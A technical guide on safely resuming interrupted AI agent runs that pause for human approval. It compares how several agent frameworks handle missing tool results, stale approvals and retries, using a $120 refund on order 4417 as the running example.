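Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) records events as an agent works, including the result of each tool that returned successfully. ADK's *Resume stopped agents* describes an agent that finishes tools A and B and then fails during tool C. When the caller resumes the run by its invocation ID, ADK restores the results of A and B and runs C again. For order 4417, ADK would restore the result of a finished refund but rerun a failed email step, even if the first email had reached the customer.

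ADK's documentation says that tools run at least once and may run more than once, so developers should add duplicate checks to tools that make purchases, for example. Developers have to turn on the resume feature. The documentation warns that this changes how confirmations work, so they should test the approval pause again afterwards.

Rewinding is a different feature. ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents* explains that it returns a session to its state before a chosen request. ADK restores its own session data, but the developer has to restore outside systems. For example, if a clerk rewinds to before the refund, the customer still has the $120.

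ADK also leaves the rewound requests out of what it sends to the model. The model's input then doesn't show that the refund happened, so the model may well propose it again if the clerk repeats the request. A clerk who sees only the rewound conversation could approve the second refund without knowing it is a duplicate. The earlier events stay in ADK's log, so the approval screen could search that log for refunds on order 4417 before letting the clerk approve another.

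## What the mismatch errors mean

A developer who resumes a run from an incomplete history often gets an error about mismatched tool calls and results. LangChain's *INVALID_TOOL_RESULTS* states the rule behind these errors. After a model replies with tool calls, the next messages must contain exactly one result for each call, with the same tool call ID. For order 4417, that means one result for call_a and one for call_b. A history breaks the rule if a call has no result or two results, or if a result has no matching call.

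The rule applies only to the messages, so a history can break it even if the customer has received the $120, and can satisfy it even if the payment service never received a request. The error helps the developer find the gap in the record, but it rarely shows what happened to the refund.

### Checks before and after the model request

An agent framework can check the history inside the developer's program and raise an exception before it contacts the model. The model's provider checks the history when the request arrives and often rejects a bad history with HTTP 400, the status code for an invalid request.

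A 503 may clear up by itself, but a 400 caused by a bad history comes back every time because the program keeps sending the same history. CNOE's *Orphaned Tool Call Repair for Bedrock Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a supervisor agent that delegates work to other agents and uses models on AWS Bedrock. After two or three turns, unanswered tool calls could break a conversation permanently. Users saw a message that the agent had recovered, then another that the recovery had failed and they should ask again. Asking again in the same conversation couldn't help while the unanswered call stayed in the history. Starting a new conversation would clear the error, but the model would have no record of the unanswered call.

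The timing of the error also helps show whether the approved functions have run. Pydantic AI checks the approval map before it runs them, so if that check fails, this attempt has issued no refund, though an earlier one may have. By the time a provider returns a 400, the refund and the email have already gone out. Suppose an earlier turn of the conversation left two results for one order lookup. The clerk approves the refund, both functions run, and the provider then rejects the history because of the old lookup. This is failure point 4, though the "invalid request" error could be misread to mean that nothing ran.

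LangChain reproduces mismatch errors with an OpenAI model that called a dummy function twice in one reply. With only one result in the history, the API returned a 400 error that listed the ID of the unanswered call. With both results, the request succeeded. With an extra copy of the second result, the API returned another 400 error, which stated that a tool message must respond to an earlier message with tool calls. This error gives the position of the offending message but doesn't mention a duplicate.

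LangChain's script made the extra copy by running the function again, which did no harm because the function only returns a string. If a history contains two results for call_a, the program may also have run the refund function twice and issued two refunds. Before deleting either result, the developer should compare the refund IDs, if the function returns them. If the IDs differ, the customer received both refunds, a total of $240.

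### Pydantic AI's checks in order

A fairly recent copy of Pydantic's source code makes five checks on an approval map before it runs any approved function:

1. **The history is empty.** The caller passed the map without the stored conversation, perhaps because it looked up the wrong one. The error has no bearing on the refund, which an earlier attempt may have issued.
2. **The history has no model reply.** A clerk can only approve calls that a model has made, so part of the record is missing. Here too, the refund may or may not have happened.
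3. **The history has no "unprocessed tool calls".** The latest model reply contains no calls. Usually the model has already written its closing reply, so the run finished and both results are further up. The caller may also have loaded an old copy of the conversation, from before the model proposed the refund.
4. **A call "was already executed".** The map has a decision for call_a, but the history already has a result for it. This is typical of failure point 4, and the check has just prevented a second refund.
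5. **Results are missing for some calls.** The IDs in the map, together with those that already have results, must match the calls in the latest reply exactly. The error lists the expected IDs and the ones it got. It doesn't show whether any of those calls ran in an earlier attempt.

All five checks pass if the stored history still ends at the approval pause and the map covers both calls. Pydantic AI then runs both functions, even if one or both already ran in an earlier attempt.

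The "already executed" error doesn't prove that the action ran, because the check looks only for a result message with the call's ID. A denied call has a result message even though its function never ran, and so does a call that ended with a request for the model to try again. A placeholder result would also trigger the error, even if nobody knows whether the action took effect. The developer should therefore read the result itself.

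This error also stops the whole batch. If the history has a result for call_a but not for call_b, resubmitting the full map raises the error and the email function doesn't run. If call_a is removed from the map, the checks pass and the program sends the email. That is correct if the email is at failure point 1, but at failure points 2 and 3 the customer may get it twice.

It is even riskier to respond to the error about missing results by adding `true` for every ID it lists, because each `true` for a call that needs approval is permission to run it. The map may also contain an extra ID from an earlier model reply. In the current version, according to Pydantic, `build_results()` compares each decision with the requests stored at the pause, so a stale or mistyped ID fails before the new run starts. But if the program crashed after the refund, the stored requests still list call_a as pending,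 so the old approval passes this check too.

### New prompts while calls are unanswered

After a crash, a clerk may type "Did the refund go through?" If the history still ends in two tool calls without results and the caller passes no approval map, Pydantic AI raises an error about a new prompt being sent while tool calls are unprocessed.

Advice about this error depends on the version. The older source code hosted by Glama also rejected a new prompt sent with an approval map. The later source accepts the two together and puts the prompt after the tool results. Pydantic's current documentation includes an example that combines them.

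Removing the prompt clears the error, but the program then tries to process the unanswered calls. According to Pydantic, calls that need approval pause the run again. The clerk sees a request to refund $120 on order 4417 and may approve it, not knowing that the money has already gone out.

### Similar errors in other frameworks

AI SDK, a TypeScript toolkit for AI applications, raises `AI_MissingToolResultsError` when a program sends a new message while an earlier tool call is unresolved. AI SDK's *Missing Tool Results Error* explains that a call usually counts as resolved if the history contains either its result or a person's response to the approval request. So if the application saved the clerk's approval of a refund before a crash at failure points 1 to 3, the error may never appear, even though the refund call has no result.

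AI SDK's remedy for a missing result is to add one, but it has to be the real result. If a developer writes "refunded" just to clear the error, the model and everyone who later reads the history will treat that guess as fact.

LangGraph's equivalent is `INVALID_CHAT_HISTORY`. The node that calls the model raises this error when it receives tool calls that have no results. LangChain describes two ways a graph can stop before its tool node returns any results. The developer may have set it to pause before that node, in which case the refund hasn't started. Or a tool may have raised an error that the node didn't handle, such as a timeout from the payment service, in which case the refund may have gone through. Both cases produce the same error when the caller sends a new user message, so the developer has to check the earlier run's logs for an exception to know which one occurred.

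Genkit, Google's framework for AI applications, checks the decision itself against the conversation stored in the session. *Agent interrupts* describes two ways to answer a paused tool. With `respond`, the caller supplies the tool's output and the tool doesn't run again, while `restart` runs the tool. A response must match a paused request by name and reference. A restart must match the original request and leave its input unchanged, so a clerk couldn't use a restart to lower the refund to $100.

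Genkit's check is meant to stop a client from forging a request. If Genkit rejects an answer, the browser may be out of date or someone may have altered the request. A match doesn't show that the refund hasn't happened. If the server crashes after the refund but before saving its result, the session still shows a paused request, and a second `restart` would match it.

### What to do after each error

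| Error | Likely failure point of the refund | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI: empty history or no model reply | Any | Find the complete history. If it no longer exists, check the payment service. |
| Pydantic AI: no unprocessed tool calls | None, as the run probably finished | Read the refund's result in the history. Discard the approval map. |
| Pydantic AI: call already executed | 4 or 5 | Read the result. If it is real and every other call has one too, continue from the history without the map. |
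| Pydantic AI: results missing for some calls | Unclear | Compare the two lists of IDs. Find out whether each missing call ran before approving it. |
| Pydantic AI: new prompt with unprocessed calls | 1 to 3, or later if the program lost the results | Check the payment service, then add the real result. |
| `AI_MissingToolResultsError`, `INVALID_CHAT_HISTORY`, or a 400 that lists unanswered calls | 1 to 3, or later if the program lost the results | Check the payment service, then add the real result. |
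| A 400 for a duplicate result | 4, if this attempt ran the refund | Save the new results first. Compare the duplicates before deleting one. |
| Genkit: resume request doesn't match the session | Unclear | Reload the request from the server. Check for a refund before any restart. |

When a 400 error lists unanswered calls, the developer should also check whether the listed ID belongs to an older call and whether this attempt has just run the refund. If both are true, the refund is at failure point 4, and the developer should save its result before repairing anything.

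### Repairs that hide a possible refund

Several frameworks repair a mismatched history automatically. The repaired history satisfies the provider, but it can mislead the model.

Eino, an agent framework in Go, has an optional component that scans the history before each model call and fills in missing tool results. By default, it inserts a note that the call "was canceled" because another message arrived before it could finish, according to CloudWeGo's *PatchToolCalls*. That may be accurate when a user interrupts a tool. But CloudWeGo also recommends the component for sessions that lost some results during a restore, and those calls may well have finished.

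Suppose the run for order 4417 stops at failure point 3. The payment service has refunded $120, but the stored history ends in two calls without results. The clerk asks what happened, and a repair like Eino's marks both calls as cancelled. The model then replies that the refund didn't go through and proposes it again as call_c. The clerk approves, and the customer has now been refunded $240. No check on IDs can catch the duplicate, because call_c is a new call with exactly one result. The repair also removed the only sign in the history that a refund might have run, which was the missing result for call_a.

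The false statement can also spread. Eino keeps the placeholder in the agent's state, so later model requests include it. CloudWeGo recommends running the repair before any component that summarises the conversation, so a summary could repeat the claim that the call was cancelled but omit the tool call ID needed to check it.

Other projects word the placeholder differently. The commit *refactor(agents): extract transcript repair module*, for the Clawdbot agent, inserts a note about a "missing tool result in session history" and flags it as an error. The note is accurate, but a model may take the error flag to mean that the refund failed. Pydantic's placeholder has the neutral outcome "interrupted", but its message places the interruption before a result. This is wrong at failure point 3, where the payment service did return one. LangChain's Deep Agents library has a similar component, *PatchToolCallsMiddleware*.

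Eino lets the developer supply the text. CloudWeGo's example states that the tool's execution "was skipped", which is no safer for a refund. A better message would be "The outcome of this refund is unknown. Check the refunds on order 4417 before proposing another." A model could ignore this message, so the program should also block a new refund on the order until someone has checked.

Deleting the unanswered calls is worse, though LangChain lists it as one fix for `INVALID_CHAT_HISTORY`, alongside adding the missing results. After the deletion, the history contains the clerk's request for a refund but no sign that the model acted on it, so the model may well propose the refund again, as after a rewind in ADK.

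A repair can also delete evidence that a refund succeeded. Pydantic AI removes a result if its tool call is missing from the history, since no provider would accept it. If a program trims an old conversation and cuts the model's reply containing the refund call but keeps the result, the repair removes the last record of the payment from the model's input. Someone auditing refunds would want that result, so Pydantic's claim that the repairs silently drop nothing meaningful holds only for what a provider can accept. The repair keeps duplicate results, which preserves any sign of a double refund.

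Pydantic AI is more cautious about calls that could still get a real result. It fills in missing results at the end of a history only if the last message is marked "interrupted", which Pydantic lists among the changes in version 2. Without that mark, a new prompt raises the error described above. A developer who wants to abandon the calls can run `repair_messages()`, which inserts placeholders for the missing results. If the call was a refund, someone should check the payment service first.

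### When a repair is harmless

A repair is safe if the unanswered call has no significant side effect. In CloudWeGo's example, the agent is looking up the weather and the user's location when the user decides the location isn't needed. Marking the location lookup as cancelled does no harm.

It is also safe if the call never started. For example, a clerk may abandon a refund request without approving it, or a model's reply may break off partway through a tool call, leaving the program without complete arguments. Pydantic AI closes such a call with a placeholder if a new prompt follows. In both cases, the program needs evidence that the function didn't run.

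For any other call, the developer should save a copy of the history before repairing it, and record the ID and arguments of each unanswered call where the repair can't change them. Someone can then check whether a $120 refund on order 4417 went through, even after the repaired history marks it as cancelled.

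## Why the earlier approvals must not be sent again

An approval map records what a person has permitted, and it doesn't change when the program acts. For order 4417, `"call_a": true` means a clerk allowed one refund of $120. The entry stays the same after that refund, and even after an accidental second one. A developer who sends the map again after the 503 therefore depends on some other record to prevent a second refund.

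A record of approval does not show whether the action ran. In Genkit's example of a $50 transfer, the client answers the approval request with `approved: true` and the approver's address. That answer is stored in the history as the tool result, so the result shows who agreed but not whether the money moved. In Pydantic AI, a function can check `tool_call_approved`, but this value is true whenever an approved call runs, so the function can't use it to detect a repeat. OpenAI recommends recording both the decisions and the execution outcomes.

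### Three ways to resume order 4417

Suppose the run stopped at failure point 4. The refund and the email have gone out, and the caller has saved both results. The caller now has an old history that ends at the approval pause, an updated history that ends with two tool results, and the old approval map.

| What the caller passes | What Pydantic AI does | Total refunded | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|
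| Old history, old map | Runs both functions again | $240 | 2 |
| Updated history, old map | Raises an error before running either function | $120 | 1 |
| Updated history, no map | Sends the two results to the model | $120 | 1 |

Pydantic documents resumption as one function call that takes the history and the approval map, so an ordinary retry loop around that call passes the old versions of both again. On a third attempt, the payment service would reject the refund, but the customer could still get a third email because the refund and email functions run at the same time.

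A run resumed with the updated history and no map needs no permission because no calls are pending. In the source code that Glama hosts, a run without a new prompt sends the last message, which contains the tool results, to the model as the next request and skips the code that runs tools.

Pydantic AI raises an error when a caller sends the old approval map with the updated history. This protects only callers who kept the updated history, because Pydantic AI compares the map with whatever history the caller passes in and keeps no separate list of used approvals. A developer can also lose the protection by going back to the old history to get rid of the error.

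Developers should test this check on a reply that also contains a call needing no approval, such as an order lookup. Pydantic AI stores the lookup's result in one message and the approved calls' results in the next. The check in the older source examines only the first message, so it misses the repeat unless the framework has already merged the two.

Drupal's *AI agent runner resume state* proposes relying on the history in a similar way. On resumption, the program would look for tool calls without results and run them. This works in the proposal's case, where the agent stops before it runs the tools, but after a crash, a call without a result may already have run.

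### Approvals that the caller doesn't send separately

In some frameworks, leaving out the map isn't enough. TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* describes a design in which the browser writes the clerk's decision into the tool call's entry in the message history. The server runs the tool when it receives a history containing an approval. If the connection fails before the result reaches the browser, the browser's history still contains an approved call without a result. Sending that history again could repeat the refund unless the server has its own record of the result.

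*Human-in-the-loop approvals* (2026), a guide to Microsoft's Agent Framework, documents another bug. Agents hosted on Microsoft's Foundry service can continue a conversation by referring to the previous response's ID. If that response had resolved an approval, the service ran the approved tool again on the next turn, whatever the user had written, without showing an approval request. A clerk who asked about delivery times after the refund could have triggered a second $120 refund.

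The guide places the bug in the hosting layer, based on a test that called the hosted agent directly, without the user interface. As a workaround, it suggests not storing the ID of any response that resolved an approval. The next turn starts without a link to that response, so the agent loses a little of its memory of the conversation. *Human-in-the-loop approvals* lists the bug as still open in July 2026, so developers should check its current status.

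### Partly used approval maps

If the history has a result for call_a (the refund) but not for call_b (the email), the clerk's permission for the refund is used up, but the permission for the email may not be. Each entry in the map therefore needs its own status. A single "used" flag for the whole map would block the email if set and allow a second refund if unset.

In Pydantic AI, the caller can get the same effect by removing call_a from the map, after finding out whether the email went out.

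A smaller map wouldn't work in AG-UI, which needs all the answers together, so the protocol requires that an agent can safely receive the same answer to the same interrupt twice. A caller may send both approvals again, and the agent must recognise that the refund has already happened. This is a good rule, but it depends on a record of completed actions that the agent's developer has to build. A caller shouldn't rely on it without first testing it on a harmless tool.

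### Matching each decision to one exact call

Matching decisions by position can apply a clerk's answer to the wrong question, as in LangGraph when the order of the questions changes. Matching by tool name fails when the model's reply contains two calls to the same tool. If the model proposes refunds on orders 4417 and 4502, a table with one entry for `issue_refund` can't hold an approval for one and a denial for the other.

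Sample code sometimes contains this mistake because it handles only one request. Genkit's transfer example finds the pending request by name and takes the first match. With two pending refunds, it would answer the first even if the clerk was looking at the second. Genkit's check would accept the answer because it matches a pending request. The sample code in *Human-in-the-loop approvals* stores one pending request ID per conversation. If the refund and the email both need approval, the later ID replaces the earlier one, so a "yes" to the refund could approve the email.

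The tool call ID solves these problems, but the approval should also cover the exact arguments. *ToolApprovalResponseContent.cs*, part of Microsoft's .NET libraries, defines an approval response that carries the request ID, the decision and the tool call. In Microsoft's Python framework, some resumed calls used to read their details from state stored separately from the approved request. *Python: Additional bug fix for declarative workflows* (peibekwe, 2026) changed them to use the exact data the person approved. Its new tests cover several approvals that are pending at once or arrive out of order.

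Microsoft continued this work in November 2026 with a release that ties approvals to the stored calls, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

The history may also omit changes the clerk makes to the arguments. Suppose the clerk lowers the refund from $120 to $100. In the older Pydantic AI source, the function receives $100, but the tool call in the history still shows $120. If the developer then discards the map and the refund's result doesn't include the amount, the history shows only the wrong figure. Someone who searches the payment service for a $120 refund will find nothing and may issue one, bringing the total refunded to $220.

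### Standing approvals

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, an ordinary approval covers one tool call ID. Setting `always_approve=True` lets later calls to the same tool run without asking for approval. The SDK stores this standing approval in the run's state, so it still applies after the program saves and reloads the state.

Suppose a clerk gave a standing approval for refunds earlier in the run, and the process died at failure point 3 on order 4417. After a restart, the model may propose the refund again as call_c, and the standing approval would let the program refund another $120 without prompting anyone. An ordinary approval for call_a wouldn't cover call_c, so the SDK would prompt the clerk, who might notice the duplicate.

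A stricter approval rule may not help. The SDK can use a developer's function to decide whether a call needs approval, and that function could require approval for a second refund on the same order. But the SDK then checks for a stored decision, and if it finds a standing approval, it runs the call without asking.

Starting with a new context object may not help either. OpenAI says the JavaScript version merges the saved approvals into the new context by default. Its `replace` setting uses the new context as given. This should leave the old approvals out, but developers should test it before relying on it.

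Recovery code should remove standing approvals for tools with side effects before it resumes a failed run. It should also avoid shortcuts such as Pydantic AI's `approve_all=True`, which approves every pending request that has no explicit decision. If the program applies this setting to the requests stored at the approval pause, it approves the refund again.

### What a safe approval record contains

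The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Under its 2026 rules, a tool server can respond to a call by returning some state and a request for a person's input. The client then repeats the call with the same state and the person's answer.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) advises servers to protect this state from tampering and to tie it to the user, a short expiry time and a digest of the call's important parameters (a short value computed from them, which changes if they change). It also warns that these measures don't guarantee that the state is used only once. A server that needs that guarantee has to enforce it with its own record.

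That warning applies to a retry after a 503. The retry comes from the same user, has the same arguments and may arrive seconds later, so it passes all of these checks. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a person approves a database change. The server signs the approval state, checks that the arguments match and rejects the state after five minutes. Caldeira doesn't describe a record of used approvals, and without one, a retry after two minutes would pass. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that MCP leaves the policy on repeated use to implementers.

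A safe record for the refund therefore needs a status as well as the details of the approval:

| Field | Value for the refund | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation ID and tool call ID | The order 4417 conversation, `call_a` | Identifies one call |
| Tool and exact arguments | `issue_refund`, order 4417, $120 | Prevents the approval from covering another amount |
| Approver | The clerk's account | Shows who gave permission |
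| Expiry | 30 minutes after the decision | Prevents use after circumstances may have changed |
| Status | "unused", "in use" or "used" | Prevents a second use |

The record of used approvals shouldn't depend on the run ID. Pydantic gives each resumed run a new run ID, so a program that looked for used approvals under that ID would find none. Pydantic recommends using the conversation ID to link the pause to the resumption.

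Restoring an older copy of the agent's state can make a used approval look unused, so the record of used approvals should be in a database that the restoration doesn't change.

### Two workers resuming at once

Suppose automatic retry code restarts the run just as a clerk clicks "Try again". Two worker processes load the same old history, which contains an approved refund without a result. Pydantic AI's check can't prevent a duplicate refund, because neither worker has saved a result yet.

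A status field alone doesn't solve this. If each worker reads the status and then updates it in a separate step, both can read "unused" before either makes a change. The check and the change have to be atomic, which means that the database performs them as one indivisible step:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'in use'
WHERE conversation_id = 'order-4417'
  AND tool_call_id = 'call_a'
  AND status = 'unused'
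  AND expires_at > CURRENT_TIMESTAMP;
```

The database reports how many rows it changed. A worker may issue the refund only if the answer is one.

| Step | Separate read and write | Atomic change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1 reads "unused" | Worker 1 changes one row |
| 2 | Worker 2 reads "unused" | Worker 2 changes no rows and stops |
| 3 | Worker 1 writes "in use" and refunds $120 | Worker 1 refunds $120 |
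| 4 | Worker 2 writes "in use" and refunds $120 | No further refund |
| Total refunded | $240 | $120 |

Before the update, the worker should compare the arguments of the call it is about to run with the stored ones. After the refund, it should save the tool result and change the status to "used". If the result and the status are in the same database, one transaction can save both, so a crash can't leave a "used" approval without its result.

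A crash can still leave the status at "in use", which doesn't show whether the refund happened. The status should stay at "in use" until someone has evidence of what happened, because changing it back to "unused" would allow a second refund. Many job queues release unfinished work after a time limit so that another worker can take it, which is dangerous here for the same reason.

### When to ask for a fresh approval

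If the program can't reuse old approvals freely, it may have to ask people again after every failure, and a clerk who keeps seeing the same question may stop reading it. Models can also cause repeated questions by requesting a rejected call again. According to Releasebot, Microsoft's November 2026 .NET release changed the sample code to help prevent this by including an explicit reason not to retry in a rejection.

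Good approval records reduce the number of questions the program has to ask. At failure points 4 and 5, the results are already saved, so there is nothing to approve. At failure point 1, an "unused" approval is still valid if it hasn't expired and the arguments match, so the program can go ahead without asking. If the status is "in use" and the payment service confirms that the refund didn't happen and can no longer go through, the program can return the approval to "unused".

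The program should ask again if:

- the approval has expired;
- the arguments have changed, or the model has proposed a new call;
- something the clerk relied on has changed, such as the total already refunded on the order;
- nobody can establish whether the first refund happened.

In the last case, the clerk is deciding whether to risk paying twice, so the question should be "Refund $120 on order 4417? An earlier refund of $120 may already have gone through." Repeating the original question would take up the clerk's time without giving them the main reason to refuse.

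## How to continue when the results are on record

At failure point 4, only the model's closing reply is missing, and the program can get it by sending the saved history to the model again without any approvals. The same works at failure point 5, though part of the reply may already be on the clerk's screen or in the history.

A program that has just restarted doesn't know which failure point it is at, so it has to check the history first.

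### The procedure

1. Take a lock on the conversation, using an atomic update like the one for approvals, so that only one worker resumes it.
2. Load the newest saved history. If it ends in a complete model reply without tool calls, the run had finished and the program only has to show the reply.
3. Find the latest model reply and look for a result for each of its tool calls. If every call has one, go to step 6.
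4. Separate the calls that never started from those with an unknown outcome. Someone has to investigate the unknown ones before the run continues.
5. Run the calls that never started, if their approvals are still valid. Record each start before the function runs, and save each result before starting the next call.
6. Send the history to the model without any approvals. Save the reply before acting on it.

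```python
def resume(conversation_id):
    with lock(conversation_id):
        history = load_newest_history(conversation_id)
        reply = latest_model_reply(history)
        if history[-1] is reply and not reply.tool_calls:
            return reply                     # the run had finished

        missing = [c for c in reply.tool_calls
                   if not has_real_result(history, c)]
        unknown = [c for c in missing if may_have_started(c)]
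        if unknown:
            return investigate(unknown)      # no model request yet

        for call in missing:                 # none of these has started
            history.append(record_start_and_run(call))
            save(history)

        history.append(call_model(history))  # no approvals
        save(history)
        return history[-1]
```

If the new reply contains tool calls, the normal agent loop takes over, including its approval pauses.

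The lock matters even when no function is left to run, because two workers that send the same history get two replies. If each reply proposes a $10 voucher, the customer may receive two vouchers under different tool call IDs. Pydantic AI's conversation store can detect that another worker has saved the conversation in the meantime, but by then both workers may have issued a voucher.

Loading the newest history can also lead the model to repeat an action. In Pydantic's `StepPersistence` add-on, `continue_run` returns the latest complete snapshot and skips interrupted ones. If the process died while the refund was running, that snapshot may date from before the model proposed the refund. Such a snapshot would still be a valid model request, but it would contain no record of the refund, so the model might well propose it again. The `inspect_recovery` function returns the newest snapshot, the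 latest complete one, and the unresolved calls. Pydantic warns that the function doesn't infer whether a replay is safe. If the two snapshots differ, the developer should find out why before sending either one to the model.

In step 3, a denial counts as a result, but a placeholder inserted by an automatic repair doesn't. The sequence of steps 4 and 5 matters for order 4417 because the email confirms the refund. If the refund's outcome is unknown and the email never started, sending the email first could confirm a refund that never happened.

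### Resuming from tool results in Pydantic AI

When the history ends in a complete set of tool results, the caller passes nothing else:

```python
result = agent.run_sync(message_history=saved_history)
```

The framework sends the recorded results to the model. If the history ended in a model reply instead, it would go to the code that runs tools. In the older source that Glama hosts, the framework removes the request at the end of its working list, copies the results into a new request, works out the agent's instructions again, then adds the new request to the list and sends it.

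For a moment, the working list doesn't contain the results. If a function that supplies the instructions fails at that point, `capture_run_messages` shows a history that ends in two unanswered calls. An error handler that saves this list over the stored history would erase the record of the refund. The handler should not replace a saved history with one that contains fewer results.

Reusing a run ID can cause a similar loss. Pydantic rejects a run ID that already appears in the history, and its guidance for reusing one in a retry is to leave out the failed attempt's messages. For order 4417, those messages include both tool results, so the caller should keep them and let the framework generate a new run ID.

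The clerk can also ask "Did the refund go through?" at this stage. Every call has a result, so Pydantic AI accepts the new prompt and sends the results ahead of it. If the provider is still down, the caller can pass the same history to another provider's model, since Pydantic AI's message format doesn't depend on the model.

Other frameworks support this kind of resumption. In AG2, for example, the developer reloads the recorded events and supplies the tool result, and the model responds to it without the tool running again.

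### When part of a batch remains

Suppose the saved history contains the refund's result, and the records show that the email never started. The caller passes that history with a decision for the email only:

```python
result = agent.run_sync(
    message_history=saved_history,
    deferred_tool_results=DeferredToolResults(
        approvals={"call_b": True},
    ),
)
```

Before running anything, the older version of Pydantic AI builds an internal table of what to do with each call. It copies in the caller's decisions, then looks for results that follow the latest model reply and marks those calls "skip":

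| Call | Result in the history? | Decision in the map | Internal entry | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| call_a, refund | Yes | None | "skip" | The function doesn't run |
| call_b, email | No | `true` | Approved | The function runs |

The two entries cover both calls in the model's reply, so the check for missing results passes. The email's result goes into a second message, after the refund's, and the framework merges the two before it contacts the model.

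In the current version, a caller can also leave out the map, and the run pauses again for a decision on the email. According to Pydantic, this depends on a marker that the framework adds to the messages it writes when a run pauses. The marker is missing if a developer rebuilds the history by hand, for example by inserting the refund's result from an event log. The run then continues to the model, and the email may never go out. An explicit decision for call_b is safer, but it still needs testing on a rebuilt history.

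OpenAI's Agents SDK also lets a reviewer decide on only some of the calls in a batch. OpenAI explains that calls with a decision can proceed, while the others pause the run again. For order 4417, if a clerk approves the email request first, the confirmation could go out before anyone has approved the refund. The approval screen should hold back the email request until the refund's result is on record.

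### Retrying the model request inside the run

A short outage need not end the run. While the tool results are still in memory, the program can repeat the failed model request without having to resume anything. But developers use "retry" to mean several different things, some of which run tools again.

Pydantic's *Retries* lists eight layers at which an agent run can retry. A restart of the whole run, which Pydantic AI never does by itself, makes a ninth row here:

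| Layer | What it repeats | Does it run tools again? |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP transport | The HTTP request | No |
| Provider's SDK | The HTTP request | No |
| Durable execution engine | The whole model request | No |
| Model fallback | The request, with a different model | No |
| `RetryModelRequest` | The request, at the direction of the developer's code | No |
| Output retry | Asks the model to correct its final answer | Only if the model proposes a new call |
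| `ModelRetry` from a model-request hook | Sends the model feedback in a new request | Only if the model proposes a new call |
| Tool retry | Asks the model to correct a tool call | Yes, if the model calls the tool again |
| Restart of the whole run | Whatever the passed history leaves unfinished | Yes, unless the history contains the results |

The first five layers suit a 503 error that comes after the refund has run. Each attempt sends the same two tool results, and the model's input never includes the earlier failures.

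Attempts multiply when several layers are active. In Pydantic's example, the agent may make three model requests to get an acceptable final answer. There is one model, the SDK tries each request three times, and the transport sends each of those twice:

3 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 18 network requests

Adding a second model as a fallback raises the total to 36 attempts. With a ten-second timeout on each, the original 18 could take 180 seconds, plus the waits between them.

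During an outage, the first factor falls to one because the model returns no answer to correct. For order 4417, the program sends 1 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 network requests before the caller receives the 503, and the customer still has a single refund of $120. If a job queue then restarts the failed run twice, the total is again 18 network requests to the model. But if each restart begins with the old history and the old approvals, the payment service will also have received three refund requests and paid two of them.

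Pydantic recommends choosing one layer to handle retries and giving the others a single attempt. If the HTTP transport handles them, for instance, the developer sets the SDK's `max_retries` to 0. Most SDKs make three attempts by default, but those for Google, Mistral and Hugging Face make one, so a single 503 can end the run. Temporal retries the model request without limit unless the developer sets a maximum. These retries won't repeat the refund, but they can leave a clerk waiting indefinitely for a reply.

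Tool retries need separate settings. In Pydantic AI, a tool timeout triggers a retry, even though the payment service may already have issued the refund. The framework records a "retried" result and prompts the model to try again. By default, it allows one retry per tool and resets the count after a success. Setting the refund tool's limit to 0 makes the run fail at the first timeout, so someone can check the payment service before the model requests another refund. Recovery code should also treat a "retried" result from a timeout as an unknown outcome, even though the call has a result on record.

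If the retries run out, the program can wait and start another run. The retry loop has to replace its inputs once the functions have run:

```python
history, decisions = stored_history, approval_map
for attempt in range(3):
    with capture_run_messages() as captured:
        try:
            return agent.run_sync(
                message_history=history,
                deferred_tool_results=decisions,
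            )
        except ModelAPIError as error:
            save_history(captured)
            if attempt == 2 or not all_calls_answered(captured):
                raise
            history, decisions = list(captured), None
            sleep(error.retry_after or 30)
```

The first attempt uses the approvals, and later attempts use the longer history without them. `retry_after` is the wait the provider specified, if any. The check on `captured` is needed because a tool may itself call a model, and a failure inside the tool raises the same kind of error before any result exists. A real version should also stop immediately on errors that waiting won't fix, such as a rejected API key.

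Like any error handler, this loop is no help if the process dies.

### Partly streamed replies

If a reply breaks off after "I have refunded", the program can discard that text and send the saved results to the model again. The new reply may be worded differently, so the program should remove the old fragment from the screen or mark it as incomplete. An agent that writes directly to customers should hold its text back until the reply is complete, because it can't withdraw a message that a customer has read.

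`StepPersistence` doesn't restore a reply that was still streaming. Its latest snapshot ends with the tool results, so the developer can continue the same way as at failure point 4.

However, the current version of Pydantic AI sometimes keeps the fragment. If the program cancels a stream, or the reply exceeds a token or cost limit, the history can end in a model reply marked "interrupted". According to Pydantic, a run without a new prompt then executes any tool calls in that reply. Suppose the fragment includes call_c, which adds a $10 voucher and needs no approval. Resuming would issue the voucher even though the model hadn't finished its reply. If the fragment contains only text, the older source suggests that the run could return "I have refunded" as its final answer.

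Before resuming, the developer should check whether call_c, the voucher call, has started, and then remove the interrupted reply from the history. If the call hasn't started, removing the reply loses nothing. The model may propose the voucher again under a new ID, and if the tool needs approval, the new call needs its own approval.

The program should never complete a call whose arguments were cut off. A parser that adds missing brackets could read `"amount": 12` as $12 when the model was about to write $120.

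The program must keep call_c in the history if the call has already started, which can happen in a framework that runs functions before the reply is complete. If the call's result is on record, the program adds it and continues. Otherwise, the outcome of call_c is unknown.

OpenAI's *Running agents* similarly advises users of its SDK to wait for the stream to finish before treating a run as settled, and to resume a cancelled turn from its saved state. A program that stores response IDs should also wait until the stream ends, so that it never continues from an incomplete reply.

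### Histories stored by the model provider

Some providers store the conversation, so the program sends only what is new. Microsoft (2026) lists smaller requests as a benefit and less control over the model's context as a drawback. If a request fails, the program also can't tell from its own records whether the provider stored anything.

With OpenAI's SDK, an application can keep the conversation history itself, either by passing it in each time or by using a session. It can also leave the history with OpenAI by using `previousResponseId` or `conversationId`, and then it passes only the new turn. OpenAI advises choosing one method per conversation, because sending a local history to a conversation that OpenAI already stores can duplicate the context.

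At failure point 4, OpenAI already has the reply that proposed the calls, so only the two tool results are new. When using `previousResponseId`, the program sends them with that reply's ID. It can do this repeatedly because the ID always refers to the same point in the conversation.

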